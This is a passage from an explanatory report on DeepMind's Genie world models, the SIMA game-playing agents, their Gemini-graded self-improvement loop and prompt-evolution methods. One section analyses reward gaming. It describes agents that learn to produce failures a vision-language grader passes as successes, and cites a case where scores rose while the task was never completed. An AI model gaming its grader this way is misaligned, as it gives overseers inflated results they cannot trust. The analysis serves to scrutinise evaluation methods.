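| Genie 4, October 2026 | Text or image; keyboard, mouse and typed changes | Not stated | Real time, frame rate not stated | A few minutes | Up to two minutes |

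Only the first Genie has a technical paper. DeepMind presented the other three in announcements, so most of their figures are the company's own, and outsiders can't check how it measured them. The figure for Genie 2's resolution comes from Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, which also reports that the model often began to hallucinate well before its one-minute limit. The announcements don't define consistency. Gangwar reports that Genie 4's two minutes are double Genie 3's limit, so the figure probably refers to how long a scene stays stable rather than how long a session can last.

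### Is the supply of environments unlimited?

DeepMind has described Genie 2 as offering agents a "limitless curriculum", Genie 3 an "unlimited curriculum" and Genie 4 an "infinite playground" for robotics. These descriptions are true in the sense that someone can always write another prompt, but AdA's progress slowed even though XLand allowed more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. A training program needs worlds the agent can keep learning from and a way to tell whether it is learning.

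A world model supplies only part of this. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, a set of tests for world models in robotics, describe training in a learned world as a loop with three components:

aₜ ~ π(hₜ)

ôₜ₊₁ ~ P(hₜ, aₜ)

r̂ₜ = R(hₜ, aₜ, ôₜ₊₁)

The agent's policy π chooses an action aₜ based on the history hₜ, which includes the agent's instructions. Genie is the world model P, which predicts the next observation ôₜ₊₁, and a separate reward model R scores the result. Parker-Holder and Fruchter state that Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal and only simulates what follows from the agent's actions.

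In a hand-built game, the program stores a ball's position and can check whether it has reached a box. Genie produces images, so another model has to judge from them whether the agent succeeded. Regret and success rates both depend on that judgement, so none of the curriculum methods described earlier can run on Genie alone. When DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent trained in Genie 3, for example, other models had to set its tasks and score its attempts.

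Replaying a level could also be harder in Genie. PLR relies on a stored level being exactly the same each time it is replayed, as it is in XLand. A Genie prompt describes only part of a world, so the same prompt may put a different room behind the same door unless the developers can reproduce all of the model's random sampling.

Errors build up because Genie generates each frame from frames it generated earlier. Suppose every new frame has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a lasting mistake, such as a door that vanishes. Two minutes at 24 frames per second is 2,880 frames, so the chance of avoiding any such mistake is 0.999²⁸⁸⁰, or about 6%. Genie's sessions are long enough for tasks as brief as AdA's but too short for an agent to practise an hour-long job.

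Realistic images can also hide incorrect physics. Jin and colleagues note that generated videos often violate basic physical constraints. This matters more for training than for entertainment, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. If a simulated gripper can pass through the side of a cup, an agent may learn to pick up cups that way. Genie 4's helper models could create a related problem. Steering events towards the result the user asked for is useful for telling a story, but an agent learns little if its bad decisions still turn out well.

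The training data also limits variety. The first Genie could turn photographs and children's sketches into playable scenes, but the play resembled a platform game because the model was trained only on videos of such games. Later versions cover far more, but only things that people can see and hear, so Genie is still not Darwin-complete. The fixed-dataset argument also applies to a generator that never changes. New prompts can delay the loss of novelty by combining familiar things in unfamiliar ways, and a developer could keep training the generator on new video.

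DeepMind lists the simulation of several independent agents as an unsolved problem for both Genie 3 and Genie 4. This rules out the multiplayer training that XLand and AlphaGo relied on. Genie's computing demands are also a limit, because curriculum methods need a simulator fast enough to test thousands of levels. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) questions whether such expensive models will have valuable uses soon.

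"Unlimited" is therefore a misleading description of what an agent can learn. Genie still offers a much wider range of scenes than XLand, and adding a new kind takes a sentence instead of months of programming.

### Do skills learned in a generated world transfer?

Several research groups have tested whether training with a world model improves real robots. The robot studies below that report success rates did not use Genie, but they address the same objections.

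The encouraging results come mostly from short tasks on a tabletop. *World4RL* (2025) trained a robot arm's policy from demonstrations, then improved it entirely in imagined attempts. The arm then succeeded in an average of 93.3% of trials across six real tasks. But each task had only 20 trials, and the objects and the arm started in the same positions every time. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, compared with 61.4% for the strongest competing policy.

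Other results depend heavily on the robot. *WoVR* (2026) tested an earlier method, WMPO, that also trains a policy in imagination. WMPO added 13.4 percentage points to the success rate of one robot arm but only 3.4 points on a second arm with noisier movements. Over 90 trials (30 for each of three tasks), 3.4 points is about three extra successes, which could easily be chance. The researchers blame the world model's hallucinations and report that their own method, designed to be more reliable, transferred well to both arms.

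*WorldSample* (2026) points to a more serious difficulty for a general-purpose simulator such as Genie. A world model trained on generic video made poor predictions for the robot in the study until the researchers adapted it with recordings of that robot's own attempts. With the adapted model, the robot reached 95% success with 50% fewer real steps on an insertion task and 33% fewer on a sorting task. It still needed real practice, and each new kind of robot might need its own recordings.

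Better-looking predictions do not guarantee better control, either. Jin and colleagues gave several video models a simulated sense of touch and had them guide a robot plugging in an HDMI cable. One model predicted touch better than another, Vidar, on a common measure of image similarity (0.456 against 0.278), but it never inserted the cable, while Vidar succeeded in 70% of attempts. A third model inserted the cable every time but never lifted a bottle, which a simpler policy without a world model did in 80% of attempts. Jin and colleagues conclude that training in learned worlds brings gains in simulation, but that "severe reality gaps" remain when a robot has to stay in contact with objects or when a policy is moved to physical hardware.

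Hand-built simulators are still a strong alternative to generated worlds. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) used reinforcement learning in ordinary simulators to teach a reasoning model to control robots. The model's success rate on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, rose from 1.6% to 74.4%, and its skills carried over to a new robot and to the real world. Partway through training, before it had practiced any of the longest tasks, the model solved 39% of them, up from 0.4% at the start. Broad skills can therefore come from a fairly small set of hand-built tasks, which weakens the claim that agents need generated worlds, at least for robot control.

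### Testing instead of training

For now, learned worlds may be more useful for testing agents than for training them. DeepMind's robotics team built a simulator from its Veo video model and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. In the basic test, eight policies attempted five familiar tasks across 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether each eight-second video showed a success. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved.

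The team measured ranking errors with a score called mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · wᵢⱼ

Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the real success rates of policies i and j, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts the two in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest real difference among the pairs the simulator misordered, then averages these over all n policies. The same score can compare conditions instead of policies. It was 0.06 when the team tested its best policy with a changed background, small or large distracting objects, or a different object to pick up. On average, the simulator's worst ordering mistake for each condition therefore involved a real difference of about six percentage points.

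*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but help to rank policies. A developer can therefore use them to choose the better of two policies, but not to decide whether a robot is reliable enough to work near people, which depends on the actual rate. Developers can still use the simulator to find specific dangers. DeepMind's team added hazards to simulated scenes, looked for unsafe behaviour, and reproduced examples of it on real robots.

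Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, has built the most prominent application of Genie. Its engineers trained Genie 3 further to generate both camera images and the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Waymo (2026) says its Waymo World Model can simulate a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant on the road, which its cars would almost never meet on real roads. Engineers can steer the simulated car differently from the real one to see what would have happened, rearrange the road and other traffic, or describe a scene in words. Waymo intends to use these simulations to train the driving system on rare situations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026).

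Waymo's announcement does not report whether practice in these worlds makes its cars safer, or how closely a simulated drive matches a real one. Waymo can check simulations of ordinary traffic against nearly 200 million miles of autonomous driving. But it has few or no recordings of its cars meeting elephants, so the simulator is hardest to check in the situations where it would be most useful. Even an imperfect simulation of an elephant could reveal that the car fails to brake for a large unfamiliar object, but if the car does brake, that is weaker evidence that it would cope with a real elephant.

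DeepMind's own robotics work with Genie 4 is at an earlier stage. In its demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a robot's task and passes each step to Genie 4 as a caption while the simulation runs. A caption such as "pick up the cup" specifies what Genie 4 should show, but does not test whether particular motor commands would lift the cup. DeepMind's announcement gives no success rates for a real robot.

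## What are the SIMA agents, and how well do they play?

DeepMind's SIMA agents play 3D computer games much as a person would. They receive the image on the screen and an instruction in ordinary language, and they respond with key presses and mouse movements. Most 3D games accept keyboard and mouse input, so one agent can play many of them without a custom connection to each game's code.

### SIMA 1

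DeepMind announced the first SIMA in March 2024. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained it on recordings of people playing in more than ten 3D environments. Some were commercial games, such as the space-exploration game No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3, in which the player controls a destructive goat. The others were simpler worlds that researchers had built to test agents.

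SIMA 1 learned by behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict what a human player did, given the screen and the instruction. Reinforcement learning on the scale of XLand was impractical. Each copy of a commercial game needs its own graphics processor, so the team couldn't run thousands at once, and these games don't report whether a player has followed an arbitrary instruction. Most instructions took less than about ten seconds to carry out. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the announcement of the next version, credits SIMA 1 with more than 600 skills, such as turning left, climbing a ladder and opening a map.

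An agent that imitates people may ignore its instructions, because the scene often suggests what to do. If there is a carrot next to a knife and a cutting board, chopping is a good guess whatever the user asked for. To give the instruction more weight, the researchers ran the policy with and without it and exaggerated the difference:

π_CFG = π(image, language) + λ · [π(image, language) − π(image, ·)]

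Each π is the policy's scores for the possible actions, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. If λ is 1 and "turn left" scores 2 with the instruction and 1 without it, its final score is 3. An action that scores the same with or without the instruction keeps its score. SIMA 1 did noticeably worse without this adjustment.

On average, SIMA 1 performed 67% better than agents that had each trained on a single environment, which suggests that training in one game helped in others. In a separate test on No Man's Sky, it succeeded at 34% of tasks, compared with 60% for experienced players and 11% for a version of the agent that never received instructions. The judges marked an attempt as a failure if the player did something irrelevant before completing the task.

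### Building SIMA 2

SIMA 1 couldn't reply to the user or reason in words, and it understood only the vocabulary in its gameplay recordings. SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, is built around a Gemini model. Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues explain in *SIMA 2* (2025) that they chose Gemini Flash-Lite, which is less capable than Gemini Pro, because an agent in a live game has to respond quickly.

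Most of the training data came from people playing games. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards, but these descriptions may not match what the players intended at the time. In other sessions, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out, so the instruction always came before the action. The researchers split the recordings into short stretches with one instruction each. They also mixed in some of Gemini's general training data to preserve its ability to converse, reason and interpret images.

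The recordings rarely contained a player's reasoning, so the researchers selected a relatively small number of good examples and had Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue that fitted what was on the screen. They call this "bridge" data because it connects language with key presses. The added reasoning is Gemini's reconstruction, not a record of what the players thought. Some examples include moments with no action after the task is complete, so that the agent learns to stop.

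The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. Each task consisted of a saved point in a game, an instruction and a way to verify success. Contractors explored from random points and suggested tasks, and the team removed any that a person couldn't finish in time. SIMA 2 earned reward for completing a task or for correctly answering a question about the scene. In separate experiments, Bolton and colleagues tested a self-generated curriculum in which Gemini set the tasks.

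### From instruction to key press

In one of the researchers' examples, a user types "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato." SIMA 2 handles it roughly as follows:

1. The agent receives the current screen image. Its history also contains recent images, the instruction and its own earlier text.
2. The model writes a line of internal reasoning, which identifies the red house down the street on the right as the target.
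3. It writes a reply to the user.
4. It writes a short series of actions in a fixed text format. These might be to turn the view right and hold down W, the usual key for walking forward. The model can use 96 keys, mouse clicks and a set of mouse movements.
5. A separate program converts the text into real inputs, and the game responds.
6. The agent receives a new image, and the cycle repeats until it reaches the house.

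The model doesn't have to produce reasoning or dialogue every time, so it can keep walking without comment.

Gemini also lets SIMA 2 follow kinds of instructions that its gameplay data didn't include. It can carry out requests in French, German or Mandarin, although its gameplay training was entirely in English. When a user sent an axe emoji and a tree emoji, it interpreted them as an instruction to chop down a tree. Users can also draw on an image of the game to show it a route or an object.

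### Results in familiar games

Bolton and colleagues measured success in three ways. The research environments can report directly whether, say, the agent has lifted a cube. Commercial games usually can't, so the researchers wrote programs that look for particular text or colours on the screen, or certain key presses. Where neither method worked, five people watched a video of each attempt and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

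Many of these tests were harder than those from 2024. In some, a message had to stay on the screen for several seconds, or the agent had to stop acting soon after it finished the task. SIMA 1's scores on the new tests are therefore lower than its original scores.

SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's average success rate in automatic tests and human ratings. It performed nearly as well as experienced players who had the same time limits. But some limits were as short as three seconds, and players often ran out of time because they were slow to start, had a delayed connection or struggled with fine control. They did better without the limits, so the near-human result partly reflects the agent's speed. The comparison with SIMA 1 also can't show how much of the improvement came from Gemini, because the training data and methods changed as well.

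Without the gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of the programmatically scored tasks and Gemini Pro at only 7.0%, even though the researchers had worked hard on prompts to elicit correctly formatted commands. Bolton and colleagues conclude that skill at acting in 3D worlds did not emerge from training on text and images. Those were 2025 models, so we can't tell from their scores how well Gemini 4 would do.

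### Unfamiliar games

The researchers kept two games out of training to test whether SIMA 2's skills would carry over to them. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game that first became available in 2024. The other was Minecraft, where they used 50 kinds of task from a set of tests called MineDojo, such as collecting coal or fighting a zombie. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each game.

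SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 Minecraft categories, while SIMA 1 did so in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. Each task had 15 random starting setups, and the agent could succeed in some and fail in others, so SIMA 2's result does not mean it succeeded in 52% of its attempts. SIMA 2 had not played Minecraft before, but Gemini's training had covered the game extensively. ASKA is a better test of unfamiliar material because it is so recent.

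To see how hard the tasks were, the researchers recruited people who played video games but had never played these two, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic rules. On their first attempts, these players succeeded at about 19% of a sample of 16 MineDojo tasks and 32% of a sample of 25 ASKA tasks. Bolton and colleagues say SIMA 2 is approaching this level but warn against drawing strong conclusions from a direct comparison. People more often ran out of time, whereas the agent more often failed because it explored badly.

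The baseline also covers only a person's first few minutes. Players learned so quickly that after two or three tasks the researchers no longer considered them beginners. Matching these first attempts is therefore a much lower standard than matching someone who has played for an hour.

SIMA 2 also got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a game about clearing slime from a planet, while a person gave it instructions. The game requires a suction device unlike anything in training, and SIMA 2 worked out which mouse button to hold down from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen. It could also find its way to landmarks in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how reliably SIMA 2 can do these things.

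### The cost to other skills

Training a language model for one purpose can make it worse at others. Bolton and colleagues compared SIMA 2 with the original Gemini model on three standard tests. The table gives the change as a percentage of the original score.

| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
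| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

If the original model had scored 60 on the mathematics test, for example, SIMA 2 would score about 51. The researchers call the losses minor. That is fair for coding, but SIMA 2 scored about a sixth lower than the original model in mathematics and a fifth lower in science. It can still hold a conversation, though, and other groups have found that training only on actions can destroy that ability.

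### What SIMA 2 still does badly

SIMA 2 did almost as well as people at handling objects and using machines, but it was weaker at gathering resources and especially at combat. To hunt a deer in the game Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly. If the deer runs, the player has to react in a fraction of a second. The agent still has difficulty controlling a keyboard and mouse precisely and interpreting complicated 3D scenes.

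SIMA 2's memory is also limited to a short stretch of recent play, because a longer history would slow its responses. It struggles with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checks on whether each goal has been met. The researchers partly addressed this by having Gemini Pro review the recent video at intervals, keep a written summary and send SIMA 2 its next instruction. The combined system built a campfire by following a diagram.

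In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result. He said that earlier attempts to train systems to play multiple games had not succeeded, and he described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode". He was open-minded about its use in robotics but said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games." Bolton and colleagues suggest that SIMA 2's skills could eventually transfer to robots, but they tested it only in virtual worlds.

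### Newer agents

DeepMind does not appear to have released a successor to SIMA 2. In late 2026, the SIMA link on its website still led to that version. Its recent work relies more on general models such as Gemini 4 Argon, which plans the robot's task in the Genie 4 demonstration.

Four Argon agents have also finished Minecraft, as Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. The researchers put the agents in a randomly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents had no special training for the game, and nobody gave them a plan. They divided up the work through the game's chat and shared notes on what they had learned.

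These agents wrote short JavaScript programs instead of playing from the screen. The programs used Mineflayer, a software library that controls Minecraft characters. One program might make a character walk to a certain place and mine all the iron nearby. After the library carried out the movements and returned a text report, the agent wrote another program.

The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. To find an underground stronghold, an agent used objects that fly towards it when thrown. It threw two from different places and calculated where their paths crossed, which was 43 metres from the room it needed. The dragon killed the characters 69 times. About 21 hours in, one agent identified the crystals that kept restoring the dragon's health and worked out how to reach them.

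SIMA 2 struggles with tasks this long, but the Mineflayer library handled much of what makes SIMA 2's job hard. It gave the agents the exact positions of blocks and creatures, even behind solid rock, and planned routes around obstacles. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from pixels, as SIMA 2 does, "remains much harder." They also used the Easy setting and reported only one run, so it is unknown how often the team would win.

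Two community projects in September 2026 also beat the dragon with extra help. One gave a single Claude Opus 5 agent 37 high-level Minecraft tools and played on Normal difficulty. The other paired a planner with a model that selected actions, and played on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world popular for speedruns. General models can therefore plan through a very long game when software handles much of the seeing and moving, but none of these three results shows that a model can do so from the screen with a keyboard and mouse.

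## Did SIMA 2 improve itself inside generated worlds?

SIMA 2 learned to play from recordings of people and from tasks that contractors suggested. Bolton and colleagues tested whether it could keep improving without new recordings in the Viking game ASKA and in worlds generated by Genie 3, neither of which it had trained in before. A Gemini model, the reward model, scored a video of each attempt. In one of the experiments, a second Gemini model, the task setter, also decided what the agent should practise.

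SIMA 2's scores rose in both settings. It is harder to say how much of the rise reflects real skill, because in two of the three experiments the only scores came from the reward model.

### The training loop

SIMA 2's earlier reinforcement learning relied on checks that someone had to program. The new loop needs only an instruction and a video, so it could in principle run in any world the agent can play in.

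The researchers prompt the task setter to give instructions that SIMA 2 can probably carry out from its current situation. The task setter runs alongside the game and can change the task as events unfold. The researchers can steer it by rewriting the prompt or giving it the agent's latest results, so that it assigns more practice on weak skills. A language model therefore chooses the tasks, whereas PLR and ACCEL calculate a priority for each level.

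The reward model uses a written rubric to score each video from 0 to 100. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly, so unnecessary actions lower the score. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.

"Extinguish the campfire" was one of the tasks in ASKA. A round of training on it might go as follows, with invented scores:

1. SIMA 2 is standing near a lit campfire, and the task setter gives it the instruction.
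2. SIMA 2 walks to the fire, opens and closes a menu, and wanders off.
3. The reward model compares the video with the instruction. The fire is still burning, so it gives the attempt 20.
4. The program stores the attempt and its score in a bank of experience.
5. On another try SIMA 2 puts the fire out after a detour and scores 60. On a third it goes straight to the fire, puts it out and scores 85.
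6. The researchers train SIMA 2 on the stored attempts, to make it act more as it did in the high-scoring ones.
7. The updated agent returns to the game. If it can now deal with campfires but still fails at crafting, the task setter can assign more crafting.

Bolton and colleagues do not name the training algorithm behind step 6. It may train the agent only to imitate the best attempts, or also to avoid the bad ones.

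### How the researchers fitted the rubric

To calibrate the reward model, people watched two attempts side by side and chose the one that carried out the instruction better. The researchers then adjusted the prompt containing the rubric until Gemini's scores agreed with these preferences on a small set of attempts.

If people prefer attempt A to attempt B, a good rubric should give A the higher score. Preferences alone can therefore test the order of the scores, but not whether 50 is the right threshold for success. Scores of 80 and 60 fit the preference, and so do scores of 45 and 25, but the first pair counts as two successes and the second as two failures. Bolton and colleagues also collected yes-or-no judgements of success, which could test the threshold, but they do not report how often Gemini's verdicts matched people's.

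### ASKA with a fixed list of tasks

The researchers left the task setter out of the first experiment to see whether practice and scoring alone would improve the agent. People instead supplied a fixed list of tasks, which included gathering things such as berries or sticks, using objects, finding a place and opening a particular menu.

At first, SIMA 2 reached 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After repeated rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them. It had learned to find objects new to it, including a rain collector and a workshop hut, and to put out a campfire.

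People with at least several hours' experience of ASKA did the same tasks, and Gemini scored their videos too. SIMA 2's average score eventually passed theirs. This is weak evidence that it plays ASKA better than they do, because it had trained on the same tasks with the same scoring rule. A person could also lose points for looking around on the way to the berries.

### ASKA with the task setter

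The second experiment used the full loop. The researchers told the task setter to focus on skills that help a player progress, such as gathering, crafting, building and using menus. SIMA 2 struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which is quite unlike those in its training games. The task setter kept assigning crafting until SIMA 2 learned it.

To test the trained agent, the researchers typed instructions that guided it through ASKA's technology tree, the order in which a player unlocks tools and buildings. Their diagram of the tree shows the minimum needed to summon a first villager, a core part of the game. The agent got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2, and it built a shelter within the one-hour limit.

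This is the most convincing of the three results. The game determines whether a shelter exists, regardless of how Gemini would judge the video, and an hour of play requires the agent to combine many skills. But people chose the steps, so the test shows that the agent could follow instructions in an unfamiliar game, not that it could plan the steps itself. Bolton and colleagues also don't say how many times they ran the test.

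The SIMA 2 team didn't train a comparison agent on random or human-written tasks for the same length of time, so it's unclear how much the task setter's choices mattered. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has some evidence from office software. When Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, replaced GPT-5 as the task generator, the agent's score on the presentation program Impress fell only from 30.8 to 29.5. That comparison covers one program and one round of training, but it suggests that writing useful practice tasks may not require an especially powerful model.

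### Genie 3

For the third experiment, the researchers split a set of Genie 3 worlds into urban scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks involved finding something. One training task was to find a lollipop in a candy store, and one test task was to reach a red mushroom.

Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. The trained agent also beat the original on most of the test tasks, although it had practised only in urban scenes. If the scores are accurate, it learned something more general than the layout of particular streets.

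Whether a 25-point gain turns failure into success depends on the starting score. By the rubric's standard, an agent that goes from 40 to 65 now succeeds, but one that goes from 15 to 40 still fails. The focus on navigation is also a limit, since SIMA 2 could already navigate Genie 3 worlds before this training. The experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent could learn to craft, fight or use an unfamiliar tool in a generated world.

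Bolton and colleagues call this the first preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model. Clune proposed this kind of environment generator, but Genie 3 falls short of his standard. The agent practised on a given set of scenes and tasks, not the "unlimited curriculum" that Philip Ball and Stephen Spencer, two of Genie 3's developers, described in a talk abstract. The description of the experiment mentions no task setter adding new scenes or tasks.

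### Did the agent learn the tasks or the grader?

In the fixed-list and Genie 3 experiments, the Gemini reward model that trained the agent also produced the final scores. A simple formula shows why this matters. Let p be the share of attempts that really succeed, a the share of real successes that the grader passes, and b the share of failures that it passes by mistake. The reported success rate is then

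r = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Training can raise r by making the agent more skilful, which raises p. It can also raise r by teaching the agent to fail in ways that look like success, which raises b. In these made-up examples the grader always passes 90% of real successes:

| | Real success rate (p) | Failures that pass (b) | Reported success rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 34% |
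| The agent becomes more skilful | 60% | 20% | 62% |
| The agent's failures become more convincing | 20% | 55% | 62% |

Someone who sees only the last column can't tell the second row from the third.

The case in the third row can happen in practice. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated agent trained using only rewards from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. In the example task, assembling a nut, the model often declared success too early. The scores it gave the agent rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. To fix this, the researchers used demonstrations to improve the model's prompt.

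Bolton and colleagues had also fitted their prompt to human judgements, which should make this problem less severe. But they used a small set of attempts, and training can lead an agent to behave in ways not seen in that set. SIMA 2's rubric also combines completion and directness in one number, and the published description doesn't give their weights. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) warns against adding scores together in a way that lets good visual or physical scores make up for a failed task.

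Convincing failures probably don't explain all of SIMA 2's gains. The shelter was real, and published images show the agent at the rain collector and putting out the fire. It is also fairly easy to see in a video whether an agent has reached a red mushroom. The exact size of the gains and the claim that SIMA 2 outscored experienced players are much less certain.

DeepMind could have checked this with the human raters or the screen-reading programs from its other SIMA 2 tests. Bolton and colleagues give no results from either method for the agents that trained in the loop.

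Some newer test environments make independent checks easier. *GTAGym* (2026) rebuilds missions from a commercial game as separate tasks. The agent works from screenshots, while the scoring program reads the game engine's internal state. Genie 3 has no such engine, but future world models might include something similar. According to Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026), Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects hybrids in which Gemini writes code and text while Genie simulates the result. If that code tracked the mushroom's position, a program could check whether the agent had reached it.

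### Replications and similar experiments

No outside group appears to have replicated the SIMA 2 experiments. DeepMind gave early access to only a small number of academics and game developers. *Player-1* (2026), a later paper on game-playing agents, cites the Genie 3 result as a demonstration that self-improvement can transfer between environments, but doesn't repeat the experiment.

Other research does support the idea that agents can learn useful skills inside a world model. Dreamer 4, an agent described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned a model of Minecraft from recordings and then practised inside that model without playing the actual game. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings. It outperformed agents that simply imitated the recordings, as well as an earlier OpenAI agent that used 100 times more data. Minecraft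 itself determines whether a player has a diamond, so a lenient grader can't explain this result. However, Dreamer 4's world model covered only one game, and people chose the goal.

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), a robotics study, comes closer to the SIMA 2 method because it combines a world model with a vision-language model as the grader. It tested this approach on the simulated LIBERO tasks. The policies first trained on a single demonstration, then practised in the world model, and every version improved on its starting point. Even with a world model and a grader that had no training on the target tasks, the success rate reached 52.3%, compared with 47.9% for reinforcement learning with true rewards and about 500 attempts in the target environment.

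In the same experiments, more accurate world models led to larger gains, and less reliable scores from the vision-language model limited improvement on one group of tasks. The agent can still learn real skills from imperfect scores, at least in these tasks.

*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) uses a loop much like the one in ASKA. A vision-language model proposes tasks from the opening frame of a game situation. The agent gets up to five attempts at each task, with a hint from the model after every failure. The model first describes the video of an attempt in segments, without considering the task, then uses that description and the last eight frames to decide whether the agent succeeded. Separating these steps should make the model less biased toward finding success. Mistakes still matter because every task the model marks as solved is used for further practice.

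A world model can also become less accurate as the agent improves, because a better agent reaches situations that were rare in the model's training data. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) addresses this by updating the world model as the agent interacts with the real environment. Its method, DWELL, saves computing time by predicting compressed representations of the future instead of full images. DWELL had the best overall results among the trainable methods in five visual environments. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026) is closer to the Genie approach, using a video world model as a cheap substitute for real places so that an agent can adapt to a new scene without further human labels.

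### Is the loop open-ended?

Bolton and colleagues describe the process as "open-ended self-improvement" and say the agent could invent and learn new tasks endlessly. They draw on earlier accounts by Clune and by Stanley and colleagues. They did not measure novelty or learnability as the 2024 definition requires, so it is unknown whether the loop meets that definition.

The researchers could test this by saving a copy of the agent after each round and showing an observer how the first few copies performed on a wide range of tasks. The observer would then predict the success rates of later copies. Novelty would require, for example, that an observer who had seen three copies make larger errors about the tenth than about the sixth. Learnability would require that the error about the tenth shrink once the observer had seen five copies. The scores would have to come from a reliable grader, or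 the observer might only be learning to predict the reward model's mistakes.

The fixed-list experiment is a poor candidate for open-endedness because once the agent does well on every task, little of what it does will be surprising. The Genie 3 experiment has the same limitation, since it also used a given set of tasks.

The ASKA experiment with the task setter has a better claim to being open-ended. Gemini adjusted the tasks in response to the agent's results, so the argument about independent samples from a fixed distribution doesn't apply. But ASKA contains a limited number of things to build, and people had directed the task setter towards progress in the game. At most, the process might have been open-ended for a human observer over the length of the training run. A task setter that also requested new Genie worlds would have a stronger claim, though AdA's plateau shows that a very large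 supply of tasks is not enough.

### What improved, and what did the improving?

DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2*, says the agent can improve at tasks it previously failed "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". This fairly describes the agent's practice itself, but people wrote the prompts, supplied the preferences behind the rubric, made the fixed task list and chose the training method. SIMA 2 also began with skills it had learned from human players.

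"Self-improvement" is also a loose term because the tasks and scores came from Gemini models outside the agent. SIMA 2 has to respond in real time, while a reward model can spend longer scoring a finished video. If the reward model was a larger version of Gemini, the agent was partly learning from a more capable model.

According to the announcement, one version's experience can also help train the next, more capable version. This gives the successor more data but doesn't mean that SIMA 2 designs its successor. In the experiments, the agent's weights changed, but people designed the network and the training procedure.

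In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the process that produces AI systems, so each advance can speed up the next. An agent that gets better at crafting in ASKA may reach new parts of the game and collect more useful experience, but it doesn't write a better training algorithm or make Gemini a more accurate grader. A model that chooses AI research experiments, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the TasteVal benchmark, is closer to recursive self-improvement, because the results of those experiments could improve how developers train later models.

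## Does open-ended search work on text and code?

SIMA 2 learned by practising, but people designed the procedure that trained it. A search over text or code can directly change the instructions or program that control how a model behaves. Since 2023, several systems have used this kind of search to produce better prompts, new mathematics and more capable coding agents, but people always chose the problems and defined the scores.

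The systems work in much the same way. A program stores a collection of candidates, such as prompts or pieces of code. A language model writes a variation on one of them, and the program scores the result and keeps candidates that are good and, ideally, different from one another. Older evolutionary algorithms made random changes, which usually break a program or turn a sentence into nonsense. A language model makes changes that a person might try, so it wastes far fewer attempts.

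### Promptbreeder

In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), a DeepMind team that included Rocktäschel, evolved two kinds of text together. A task prompt P comes before a question and tells the model how to approach it, for example by showing all its working. A mutation prompt M tells the model how to rewrite a task prompt. The new task prompt is

P′ = LLM(M + P)

where + joins two pieces of text. Promptbreeder also rewrites the mutation prompts, using a further instruction H:

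M′ = LLM(H + M)

The program repeatedly picks two members of the population and compares their scores on batches of 100 training questions. It then replaces the loser with an altered copy of the winner.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Promptbreeder scored 83.9% with Google's PaLM 2-L model. The best hand-written prompt in the comparison scored 60.5% with the same model, and OPRO, a rival search that used a single mutation prompt, scored 80.2%. OPRO differed from Promptbreeder in other ways too, so the gap between them doesn't show how much evolving the mutation prompts helped. Current models solve such problems without special prompts, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

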